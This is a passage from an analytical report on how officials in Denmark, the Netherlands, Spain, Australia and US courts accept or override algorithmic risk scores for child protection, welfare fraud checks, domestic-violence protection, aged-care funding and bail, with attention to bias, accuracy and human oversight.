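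Some of the audit's other criticisms are weaker. The developers scaled their variables before separating the training data from the test data, so a little information leaked between the two. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which leakage greatly exaggerated a model's accuracy. With about 120,000 reports, however, the leaked averages would have been almost the same in either part of the data, so this slip probably made little difference. The developers declined to share their code and test results, which makes the size of the error harder to judge.

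### What social workers did with the score

In the pilot, social workers first rated the child's risk from 1 to 10, then saw the tool's score and could revise their rating. They changed it in 21% of cases, according to Hansen and colleagues, who draw on a 2019 study by Clara Siboni Lund. With 208 cases in the pilot, that would be about 44 changes.

This figure counts how often staff changed their rating after seeing the score, not how often their final rating differed from it, so it is not an override rate. In one case, the tool gave a 10 to a 16-year-old who had been reported for a crime. The social worker then raised her rating from 4 to 8, which was closer to the tool's score but still different from it.

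The tool's scores and the social workers' ratings were likely to differ because the two used the scale differently. The tool spread reports evenly from 1 to 10, but about half of the social workers' final ratings were 5, 6 or 7. If a social worker and the tool ranked ten children in the same order, the tool might score them 1 to 10 while the social worker gave most of them a middling number. Their scores would then differ for nearly every child, even though they agreed about which children were in more danger.

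The social worker had given the two-year-old a 9 and kept that score although the algorithm gave a 1. If the suspicion of neglect was well founded, this was the kind of correction that human review should provide. The two cases resemble the pattern in Allegheny County, where staff resisted scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. But there are only two cases, the researchers chose them because they were striking, and the published accounts do not report what later happened to either child.

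Social workers told the researchers that they ask two questions about risk rather than thinking of it as a single number. The first is whether the child is safe now, and the second is what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help. The facts that matter for one question may not matter for the other, so a worker could reasonably reject a high score on the first day and still agree with it as a long-term forecast.

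The developers say that the pilot used reports that staff had already decided on. If so, the 21% comes from an exercise in which the score could not have changed what happened to the children. Hansen and colleagues still object that nobody told the families that an algorithm was assessing their cases.

### A second model that nobody has tested in practice

The developers have since replaced the formula with a more complex model that predicts only whether a child will be placed outside the home. Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*. The most important problem they found was age, so they rank each child only against reported children of the same age. This answers the audit's main criticism in substance. It also changes what the score means, because a toddler and a teenager who both score 9 may have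 quite different chances of placement.

Given one child who is later placed and one who is not, the new model scores the first higher about 86% of the time. Among reports that raised no concern during the investigation but later led to a placement, the developers found that 60% were in the top two bands. This suggests that the score could help staff catch cases they now miss. But the top two bands contain about a fifth of all reports (roughly 10,500 of the 52,649 in the test data), so staff would also have to look again at many children who will never need a placement.

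Among children with the same score, those from better-off families were much less likely to enter care. The developers treat this as a possible bias among social workers that the model could help to reduce. They acknowledge that the difference may instead arise because these families have relatives and friends who make it safe for the child to stay at home, and the model has no data on such support. Like the job-centre caseworkers' private labels, knowledge of this support could justify departing from a score, but it is hard to distinguish from prejudice in the records.

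Villumsen and colleagues planned to give social workers more help in questioning the score. The screen would list every input alongside the score and show which ones had raised or lowered it. Families would see the screen in meetings and could point out errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw both benefits and risks in a similar display for Allegheny County. Villumsen and colleagues also planned a second pilot to find out whether social workers understood the score and its limits, and whether they and the families could challenge it. A randomised trial would then have tested the score's effect on decisions and on children.

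Neither study took place, because the researchers postponed both when doubts about the project's legality persisted despite an outside law firm's review. As of their 2024 article, no public body was using the model in its casework. Some work on such models has continued, since the team's entry in a university research database, *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk*, lists a July 2025 conference poster on lessons from a "sandbox experiment" in child welfare.

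## Dutch municipal welfare fraud scores and the investigations that follow

In Denmark's pilot, the social worker who saw the score also assessed the child. In Dutch cities that scored people on welfare, the score helped choose whom to investigate, and an official then investigated and decided whether the benefit was correct. An official who found nothing wrong could contradict the score only after the investigation. The cities nevertheless argued that the score could do little harm because a person made every decision about money.

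### Rotterdam's ranking

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and investigates up to 6,000 of them a year. From 2017 to 2021, it chose some of the people to investigate with a machine-learning model, which the consulting firm Accenture built and the city later took over. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code. It also obtained the training data, which the city had refused to release but had accidentally left in the code behind some charts.

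The model combined 315 items of information about each person into a number from 0 to 1, and the city ranked everyone by that number. People in the top tenth could be investigated. The score led to about 1,000 investigations a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an article by Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED*. The city also investigated people picked at random or by theme, such as single men in one neighbourhood.

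Staff in Rotterdam had little opportunity to override the ranking. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city invited the people with the highest scores for re-examination, with some exceptions, such as people it had recently investigated. Rotterdam had no equivalent of Allegheny County's call screener, who weighs the score against other information before anyone visits the family.

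### Caseworkers' notes as signs of fraud

Caseworkers influenced the ranking, probably without knowing it. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs were caseworkers' judgments of a person, such as whether she could persuade other people. The software also converted a field for general comments to a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the fraud model used their notes.

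Staff in Poland knew that a client's profile depended on their entries, so they could steer it. But a Rotterdam caseworker who recorded a client's low confidence in order to find her suitable help had no reason to think about fraud. Leaving a field empty could also raise the fraud score. Lighthouse Reports found that missing comments raised it slightly in one hypothetical profile, and that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude".

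In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that norms about race and gender were part of Dutch welfare practice long before the model. In their view, the city could have identified the biases in advance by examining the categories it used.

### Accuracy, gender and language

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection at finding rule breaches. AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom the journalists consulted, looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement was modest. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases. If the model did 50% better among ordinary recipients, it would have found one in about 32%, and roughly two-thirds of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong.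 Many of the remaining third may have made honest mistakes, since the city's data did not distinguish these from deliberate fraud.

To test for bias, Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic in all the training records and ran the model again. The model rated 1.25 times as many people as high risk when everyone was recorded as a woman as when everyone was recorded as a man. It rated 2.2 times as many as high risk when everyone was recorded as having poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as having good Dutch. A combined profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as that of a single Dutch man.

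These tests show that the model treated otherwise identical people differently. The city would not reveal which people in the data had broken a rule, so the tests could not show how often the model was wrong about each group.

Age had the largest effect, and the youngest people scored highest. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880. The city states in its Algorithm Register entry that the model did not process age, but age was by far the most important input in the city's own evaluations.

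### How past suspicion became training data

The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had picked some at random, some after anonymous tips and some by theme. About half of all those investigated had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, so the model learned from an unrepresentative group.

How people are selected for investigation can mislead a model even if every investigation reaches the right answer. In a hypothetical city, 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare break a rule. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 20 breaches. It also investigates 100 women after tips from neighbours and finds 50. A model trained on these 200 records will treat being a woman as a strong sign of a breach, and the city will call in more women the following year.

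Rotterdam retrained its model every year on results from all its selection methods, including the model itself. The false pattern would persist as long as most of the women's records came from tips and most of the men's came from random checks. Investigating more women would not be enough to sustain it, because the share of women with a breach would fall towards 20% if the city chose them at random.

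Rotterdam later planned a new model trained only on people it had picked at random. This would have removed the distortion caused by selection, but if investigators judged some groups more strictly, the recorded outcomes would still have passed that bias on to the model. Gemeente Rotterdam claimed in its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) that such a model would "by definition" be more effective than random selection. Random records make it possible to test that claim fairly, but the model might not perform better.

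### What happened at the interview

The city called the procedure a re-examination, not a fraud investigation. Some people only had to provide documents, while others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Imane, a mother of three whom the model ranked as high risk, attended an interview in October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery. She told the journalists that the investigators said she had brought the wrong bank statements and pressed her to log in to her account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later. Pepita Ceelie, whom the model selected in 2021, had to explain a birthday gift of €150 from her brother. Investigators found no wrongdoing but took more than five months to close the case.

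People selected without the model could suffer just as much. The city investigated one man as part of a themed check on single men and decided to withhold €6,000 from his benefits over a loan from a relative. He cleared his name in court in 2021, three years after the first letter.

According to Gemeente Rotterdam, the re-examination procedure is the same for everyone, and the official who conducts it doesn't know how the city selected the person. This guards against automation bias, as does Allegheny County's practice of withholding the score from investigators. But it also prevents the investigator from noticing when the model has picked someone for a bad reason, and from explaining the choice to that person. *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that people could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation.

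### What a fair investigation cannot correct

In its register entry, Rotterdam argues that the chance of bias is limited because the model only determines who receives an invitation. But an unfair selection produces unequal results even if the investigations that follow are fair. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 200 have broken a rule. The city investigates 50 people from the first group and 100 from the second, chosen at random within each, and its investigators make no mistakes. It can expect to find 10 breaches and investigate 40 innocent people in the first group, compared with 20 breaches and 80 innocent people in the second. The second group receives twice as many penalties, although both groups broke the rules equally often. Checking the individual decisions would not reveal the problem, because all of them were correct.

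A human decision at the end of the process is an imperfect safeguard, because investigators make mistakes too. In November 2023 a court ruled on a case in which Rotterdam had suspended a benefit and reclaimed three years of payments. In questions reproduced in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Onrechtmatige terugvorderingen in de bijstand* (2023), a councillor described the withdrawal and recovery as unlawful. The city changed its income consultants' working methods in response. Nothing published links the case to the model.

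That safeguard failed badly in the national childcare benefits scandal. Over six years, the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It had used a risk model to select some of the parents for scrutiny, and the officials who handled the cases did not stop the false accusations. The accusations left families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear, so the scandal is stronger evidence about the officials than about the model.

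### The case for targeted checks

The cities' best argument is that any system of checks will trouble some innocent people, and a good score can reduce their number. Rotterdam cannot regularly interview everyone on welfare. Gemeente Rotterdam acknowledges that a re-examination has a considerable impact on people, and says the model helped to concentrate re-examinations on those there was good reason to check. Finding an error early also limits the debt people have to repay. The city reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model's selections led to more terminated benefits and repayment demands than random or themed checks did.

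The rough figures for Rotterdam's accuracy give an idea of the possible gain.

| | 1,000 random interviews | 1,000 interviews chosen by the model | Random interviews needed to find as many breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Breaches found | 210 | 315 | 315 |
| People cleared | 790 | 685 | 1,185 |

Rotterdam agreed a number of interviews with its council each year. For every 1,000 interviews, the model found 105 more breaches than a random draw and led to 105 fewer interviews with innocent people. If the city had aimed for a fixed number of breaches instead, the model would have spared 500 innocent people an interview. The 685 innocent people still interviewed had to prove that they had done nothing wrong. More of them would have been young, female or poor at Dutch than under a random draw. Random selection spreads the burden evenly, and the people picked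 need not wonder what made them look suspicious.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of a committee that accepted risk profiling under strict conditions. The committee wanted cities to combine algorithms with random checks and selection by experts, and to use re-examinations more to help people get their claims right. It would let a model use age and missed appointments, but not gender, postcode, number of children, low literacy or caseworkers' opinions of a person's assertiveness or professional appearance. The committee's approval of age in principle does not make an estimate based on 52 young people reliable.

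### Why Rotterdam gave up its model

In April 2021, the audit office warned that inputs such as low literacy could lead to biased outcomes, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Its report prompted the city to stop using the model, which selected people for the last time in 2021. This was more than a year before Lighthouse's 2023 investigation, which some later accounts credit with ending the model's use.

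Rotterdam then tried to build a replacement. It planned to exclude any input clearly correlated with a protected characteristic, and to require that each group's share of the people selected match its share of everyone on welfare. The new model had to be only 1% more effective than random selection. The city paused the work in 2023 and later ended it after concluding that it could not rule out discrimination.

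### A scorecard that survived its abolition

Many other municipalities used a much cruder tool, the fraud scorecard (*fraudescorekaart*). This spreadsheet used a short program to assign risk points for facts such as working as a taxi driver, living in a poor neighbourhood or having a particular level of education. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred municipalities used it over two decades, although no outsider had ever validated its calculations. Officials often made extra checks on people with high scores, including unannounced home visits.

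The authorities phased out the scorecard nationally in 2020. Internal emails show that officials worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal. But a group of five municipalities near Utrecht went on using a separate program, DPS-Matrix, which contained the same calculations. Checking only for the scorecard by name would have missed this. After the journalists contacted them, four municipalities said they would stop.

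### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had also used the scorecard. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for new welfare applications. A caseworker normally reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

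Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its design let staff see how each input affected the score. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" in those records was open to interpretation. An advisory council that included people on welfare persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

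The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports obtained results that can be used to compare this measure with other measures of fairness.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
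|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last, which showed that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair on all the measures. If staff had judged non-Dutch applicants too harshly, the table would understate the model's errors about them.

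The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which agencies rarely do. Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people and men, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training records. For applicants with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to applications that staff had found worth investigating and more weight to those they had found sound. It did the reverse for applicants with Western nationalities. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. Parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. In internal tests, the corrected model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

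### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Unlike Rotterdam, it let staff reject a flag before the full investigation. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff also received instructions and training on automation bias. The city called this "meaningful human intervention", a phrase similar to those lawyers use to test whether a decision is automated.

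The pilot failed on both of the city's aims. Investigations went up, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. The first employee's check evidently did not keep the number down, unless the count includes applications that this employee sent back. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training records were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably overestimated the risk of a problem. A higher threshold could have corrected for this.

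The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Part of this may be chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, which is a 22% gap. If both groups had the same underlying risk of being wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in thirteen. Even so, the pilot did not give the city the evidence it needed that the model was fair.

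The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that it would have been hard to justify a model with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Stopping Smart Check was reasonable, since the model had shown no advantage that could justify the risk. But this meant that caseworkers again chose which applications to investigate, and the city had measured their bias without correcting it. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare decisions. The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than a staff member at making this choice.

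### How Dutch cities choose people now

Rotterdam went back to random selection for its re-examinations, and in September 2023 it told the council that it used no algorithms in fraud investigations (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). The city also cut the number of penalties from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021 and relaxed its rules on money from friends and relatives. These changes probably helped people like Ceelie more than a better model would have, because investigators could hold less against them.

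In Amsterdam, a second person checks every decision on an application, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie*. The city also wants to distinguish more sharply between mistakes and deliberate abuse. One of its newer tools retrieves income data so that people on welfare no longer have to fill in a paper declaration. These declarations were a common source of errors, so the tool prevents some of the mistakes that fraud models were meant to find.

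Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam, dropped its own fraud algorithm in 2021 after the research organisation TNO found that it gave different results for the same input. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) points out that abandoning a tool also has a drawback, because civil servants then have to do more of the work by hand.

Municipalities still use software to choose whom to check. Entries in the Algorithm Register from 2024 and 2025 list tools in use that compare welfare records with income data, filter people by their assets, or select addresses where several unrelated adults are registered. These tools search for particular facts instead of estimating a general risk of fraud, so an official can explain why someone was selected and that person can respond. They can still lead to checks on people who have broken no rule,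 such as flatmates who share a home because none of them can afford one alone.

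## Assessments that staff seldom or never override in Spain and Australia

In Rotterdam, an investigator could still find that a high-scoring person had done nothing wrong. In Spain's system for protecting women from violent partners and Australia's system for funding care at home, the tool's result more directly affects what a person receives. Spanish police rarely change that result, and Australian assessors cannot change the level of ongoing home care.

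### How VioGén sets a level of protection

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police fill in a questionnaire in VioGén, a system overseen by the Interior Ministry. The questions cover matters such as money problems and controlling behaviour by the man. The software gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the weights, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas. The total determines the level of risk, the lowest of which is "unappreciated", often translated in English-language reports as "negligible".

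In a statement for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, described the formula as simple. Answers that research has linked to repeat violence count most. He declined to disclose the exact formula.

The officer then chooses from the protective measures for that level. At the lowest levels, police check on the woman discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home.

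Officers can manually raise the risk level if they think the danger is greater. Eticas, AlgorithmWatch and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) all describe this as a power to raise the level. That protects a woman from an officer who doubts her account, but it also means police spend some time on cases with inflated ratings.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

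Almost every account of VioGén reports that officers accept its rating about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave about the same figure to *The New York Times* for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether anyone had measured the rate again. It is also unclear which assessments the percentage covers. Police assess many women more than once, and officers have less reason to depart from the rating in a routine reassessment than after a first report.

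Whatever the exact denominator, the 95% includes cases where the officer examined the rating and agreed with it, and cases where the officer barely looked. An officer who thought the level too high but could not lower it would also count as accepting it. Some agreement is to be expected because officers fill in the questionnaire themselves, and an officer could choose answers to reach a particular level, as some Polish job-centre clerks did. Eticas's conclusion that the system, in effect, decides what protection each woman gets may be true, but the 95% figure is not enough to establish it.

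More data could settle the matter. Police could record the officer's own rating before the software displays its level, as the Danish child-protection pilot did. If these ratings nearly always matched VioGén's, it would mean that officers mostly accept its levels because they agree with them. Specialists could also rate a random sample of files without seeing VioGén's level. Their ratings would show how many of VioGén's underestimates the officers had corrected, and how many of the officers' increases were justified.

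Records of later violence are harder to use because when an officer raises a woman's risk level, she also gets more protection, which may prevent the violence that would have proved the officer right. Logs of which documents officers opened, and for how long, would at least show whether they had time to find a reason to disagree with the assessment.

### Deaths after low ratings

In 2022, police in Madrid accepted the algorithm's low risk rating for Lobna Hemid, who went home with no further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody and killed her seven weeks later, according to Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), which draws on the *New York Times* investigation.

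By the government's count, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A later report by ABC News in Australia put the number at 274. The *Times* examined a judicial review of 98 of the homicides and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Among all women assessed, about 8% of those rated negligible and 14% of those rated low had reported further harm.

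Whether the figure of 55 out of 98 shows that the tool fails depends on how common low ratings are. Eticas found that 45% of all cases were rated at the lowest level. If a further 40% were rated low, a tool with no predictive power would have put about 83 of the 98 women killed in the bottom two groups. A count of 55 would then mean that VioGén had identified many of the women in greatest danger. If only 10% more were rated low, 55 would be no better than chance. VioGén also predicts repeat abuse in general, and killings are a tiny fraction of that.

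López Ossorio told ABC News that the technology needed continual improvement and that other institutions had to improve with it. He also pointed out that risk varies over time. A rating may be right on the day of the report and wrong seven weeks later, so checking it once is not enough. The criminologist Juan José Medina Ariza told The Markup that published evaluations have been fairly positive, though critics object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government. The 95% figure and the review of 98 homicides both predate Spain's 2025 revision of VioGén, so neither measures how the current version performs.

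### An Australian assessor who must accept the result

Older Australians who want publicly funded help at home first see an assessor, who may not have clinical training if the case is simpler, according to My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). The assessor works through a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which can take three hours for someone with complex needs. About a quarter of assessments happen by phone. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding under a programme called Support at Home. It considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and finally any complicating factors. An official called the assessment delegate makes the formal decision.

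In May 2025, official guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the result, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). The government removed that power when the programme began on 1 November 2025. Officials later told the Senate that the government had decided to do so before the 2024–25 budget, so the guidance included a power that ministers had already decided to abolish.

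The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes briefing notes from October 2025 that state the ban explicitly. An assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the computed level. Staff may override the tool only to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. A prepared answer in the notes confirms that there is no exception for First Nations people. The software then still accepted a prohibited override if the assessor typed in a reason. The department planned to enforce the ban by monitoring overrides and raising them with the organisations that employ assessors.

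The department bases the ban on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets criteria for each level. Senator Paul Scarr objected in a March 2026 speech that the rule does not mention overriding (Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*). The rule could still prevent overrides without mentioning them, because a delegate has nothing left to decide once a person meets the criteria. However, according to an internal email among the released documents, the rules leave out the equations for the complicating factors. Delegates therefore had to apply a result they could not work out from the rules.

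At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that staff have filled in the tool properly and that it accurately represents the person, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If every answer is correct, the delegate cannot change the funding level, even when it is plainly too low. Assessors can describe unusual circumstances in free-text fields, which help them write a support plan but don't affect the funding level.

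### The case for equal treatment

The department's first argument for the ban is that decisions under the old system were inconsistent. Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20–25% of home-care packages at the top level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in age or health might explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

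Pugh also cited about $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed, but this is weaker evidence. The old programme set no limit on how much people could carry forward, as Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* notes, and the average balance was about $14,000. Some people may have been saving for a later illness or unable to find a provider.

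Consistency can be valuable and still leave a serious problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people all need level 5. Assessors with full discretion give level 5 to 800 of them, level 4 to 100 and level 6 to the other 100. An algorithm gives level 5 to 950, but puts 50 people with a rare illness at level 3 because no question covers its effects. The algorithm makes a quarter as many errors, but they are larger, they all affect people with the same illness, and an assessor who recognises the illness cannot correct them.

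An override would help those 50 people if assessors used it mainly for them. If assessors also raised the level for every client who argued, the old inconsistency would return, along with its cost. The department's worry about this is legitimate, but it could have addressed it without a complete ban by requiring a second clinician's agreement, or by capping the number of overrides and auditing them.

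Some assessors told HelloCare (2026) that the process felt like "Russian roulette", and one of them had resigned in protest. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Complaints like these show that errors occur, but not how often.

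Another criticism, made in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, is that errors compound across the 11 clinically validated measures the tool draws on. If an assessor used all 11 and each was right 95% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong in 43% of assessments. Funding would be affected less often, because assessors use only the measures a person needs and one wrong answer may not change the funding level.

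The department had less evidence for removing human judgment than for using the algorithm. It built the algorithm on 22,002 trial assessments from 2023. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether the data were fit for a system used alongside human funding decisions. The firm advised running such a system for a period before using it to determine funding directly. The review's scope did not include whether the tool could be used without a human decision-maker.

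By the April hearing, people had made about 800 requests for review, and the department had changed 24 of the 181 decisions it had finished reviewing. Liao, writing for the website Aged Care Guide, gives later totals: 92 decisions upheld, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 from people without standing to apply. Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions they either upheld or changed. The error rate across all assessments must be much lower, because people with weak cases are less likely to apply, but many people with a wrong result never ask for a review.

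### Changes in 2026

The department's first response was to let assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment. Experts called this a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps when an answer was wrong, but if the answers were right and the level was still too low, an assessor can raise it only by recording a less accurate answer, which then enters the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

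On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, which the government opposed, to let assessors overrule the tool when it underestimated a person's needs or priority. Like Spanish police, assessors could have raised the result but not lowered it, so overrides would have protected older people but could only have increased the cost. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, had instead promised a separate form of human oversight.

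The bill had not changed the law by 26 October, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool. The Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the system a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had published information about the algorithm earlier that month, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The investigation did not assess whether the results were clinically correct or how many were wrong.

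The department only noted that recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

### The plan for disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme has planned a similar arrangement. An assessor would conduct a three-hour interview using a tool called I-CAN, and a computer program would turn the answers into a budget, according to the professional body Dietitians Australia (2026). The scheme had long used automation, with plans starting from a "typical support package" based on age, disability and level of function, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*.

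Citing an internal briefing, Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 a new limit on staff, who would have no discretion to amend the computer-generated plans. Staff would still approve each budget, but if one looked wrong they could only request another assessment with different inputs, according to *The NDIS is introducing computer-generated plans. Here's what that means* (2025), a news explainer. The agency says publicly that trained staff, not automated systems, approve plans. This is compatible with the reports, because staff can approve a budget without having the power to change it.

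According to the briefing, the Administrative Review Tribunal would also no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the case back for another assessment, as CathNews reported from the Guardian's investigation. A second interview could correct an answer recorded wrongly in the first. But if the formula gave too little weight to a rare combination of disabilities, an accurate second interview would produce the same inadequate budget, and the person could win the appeal without getting any more help.

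| | Spain's VioGén | Australian aged care, October 2026 | Australian disability plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the result sets | Police protection | Level of home-support funding | Support budget |
| May staff change the result? | Yes, upwards | No | No |
| What else can they do? | Choose measures within the level | Correct the answers | Request a new assessment |

The agency said the method would collect information more consistently, make budgets fairer and spare people the cost of reports. An executive confirmed to a Senate committee that the agency's modelling showed savings. In People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, a joint statement, disability organisations replied that there was no guarantee assessors would consider participants' written evidence. Such a guarantee matters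 most for people whose needs a standard interview fails to capture.

The agency had planned to begin in July 2026. In March, according to Barrett's *AI in the NDIS*, the news site Crikey reported on internal documents in which senior technology staff warned that the policy design was in chaos and the July date was at critical risk. The reported limits on staff and the tribunal therefore describe a design that was still unsettled, and they do not yet show how such budgets work in practice.

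## Judges with pretrial and sentencing risk scores

In the American courts that researchers have studied most closely, a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail or a sentence and can depart from it without anyone's approval, a freedom that Australia's aged-care assessors lack. Courts also keep records of missed hearings and new arrests, and some assign cases to judges almost at random. Researchers can therefore measure judges' overrides better than those of most other officials.

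### How often judges depart from the tool

Most of the evidence comes from four places. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers bail in Kentucky, and *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) covers sentencing in Virginia.

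| Court | Overrides of harsher recommendations | Overrides of more lenient recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 48% | 11% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 54% | 12% |
| Kentucky, bail | Tool made none | About half |
| Virginia, sentencing of nonviolent offenders | Tool made none | More than half |

The Kentucky figure is a rough calculation from Albright's estimates. In the first two courts, judges rejected harsh recommendations more than four times as often as lenient ones. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected lenient recommendations far more often, but lawmakers there had designed the tools to make judges more lenient. In Kentucky, 90% of cases qualified for a recommendation of release without money bail, which judges had previously granted in only 32%. The recommendation applied to scores below 14 on a scale that ran to 24. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would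 have matched the judges' existing practice, so it would probably have produced far fewer overrides.

### What the Dane County judge did with the score

An earlier paper on the Dane County trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessment uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. The interim data cover 948 hearings with the assessment and 943 without it.

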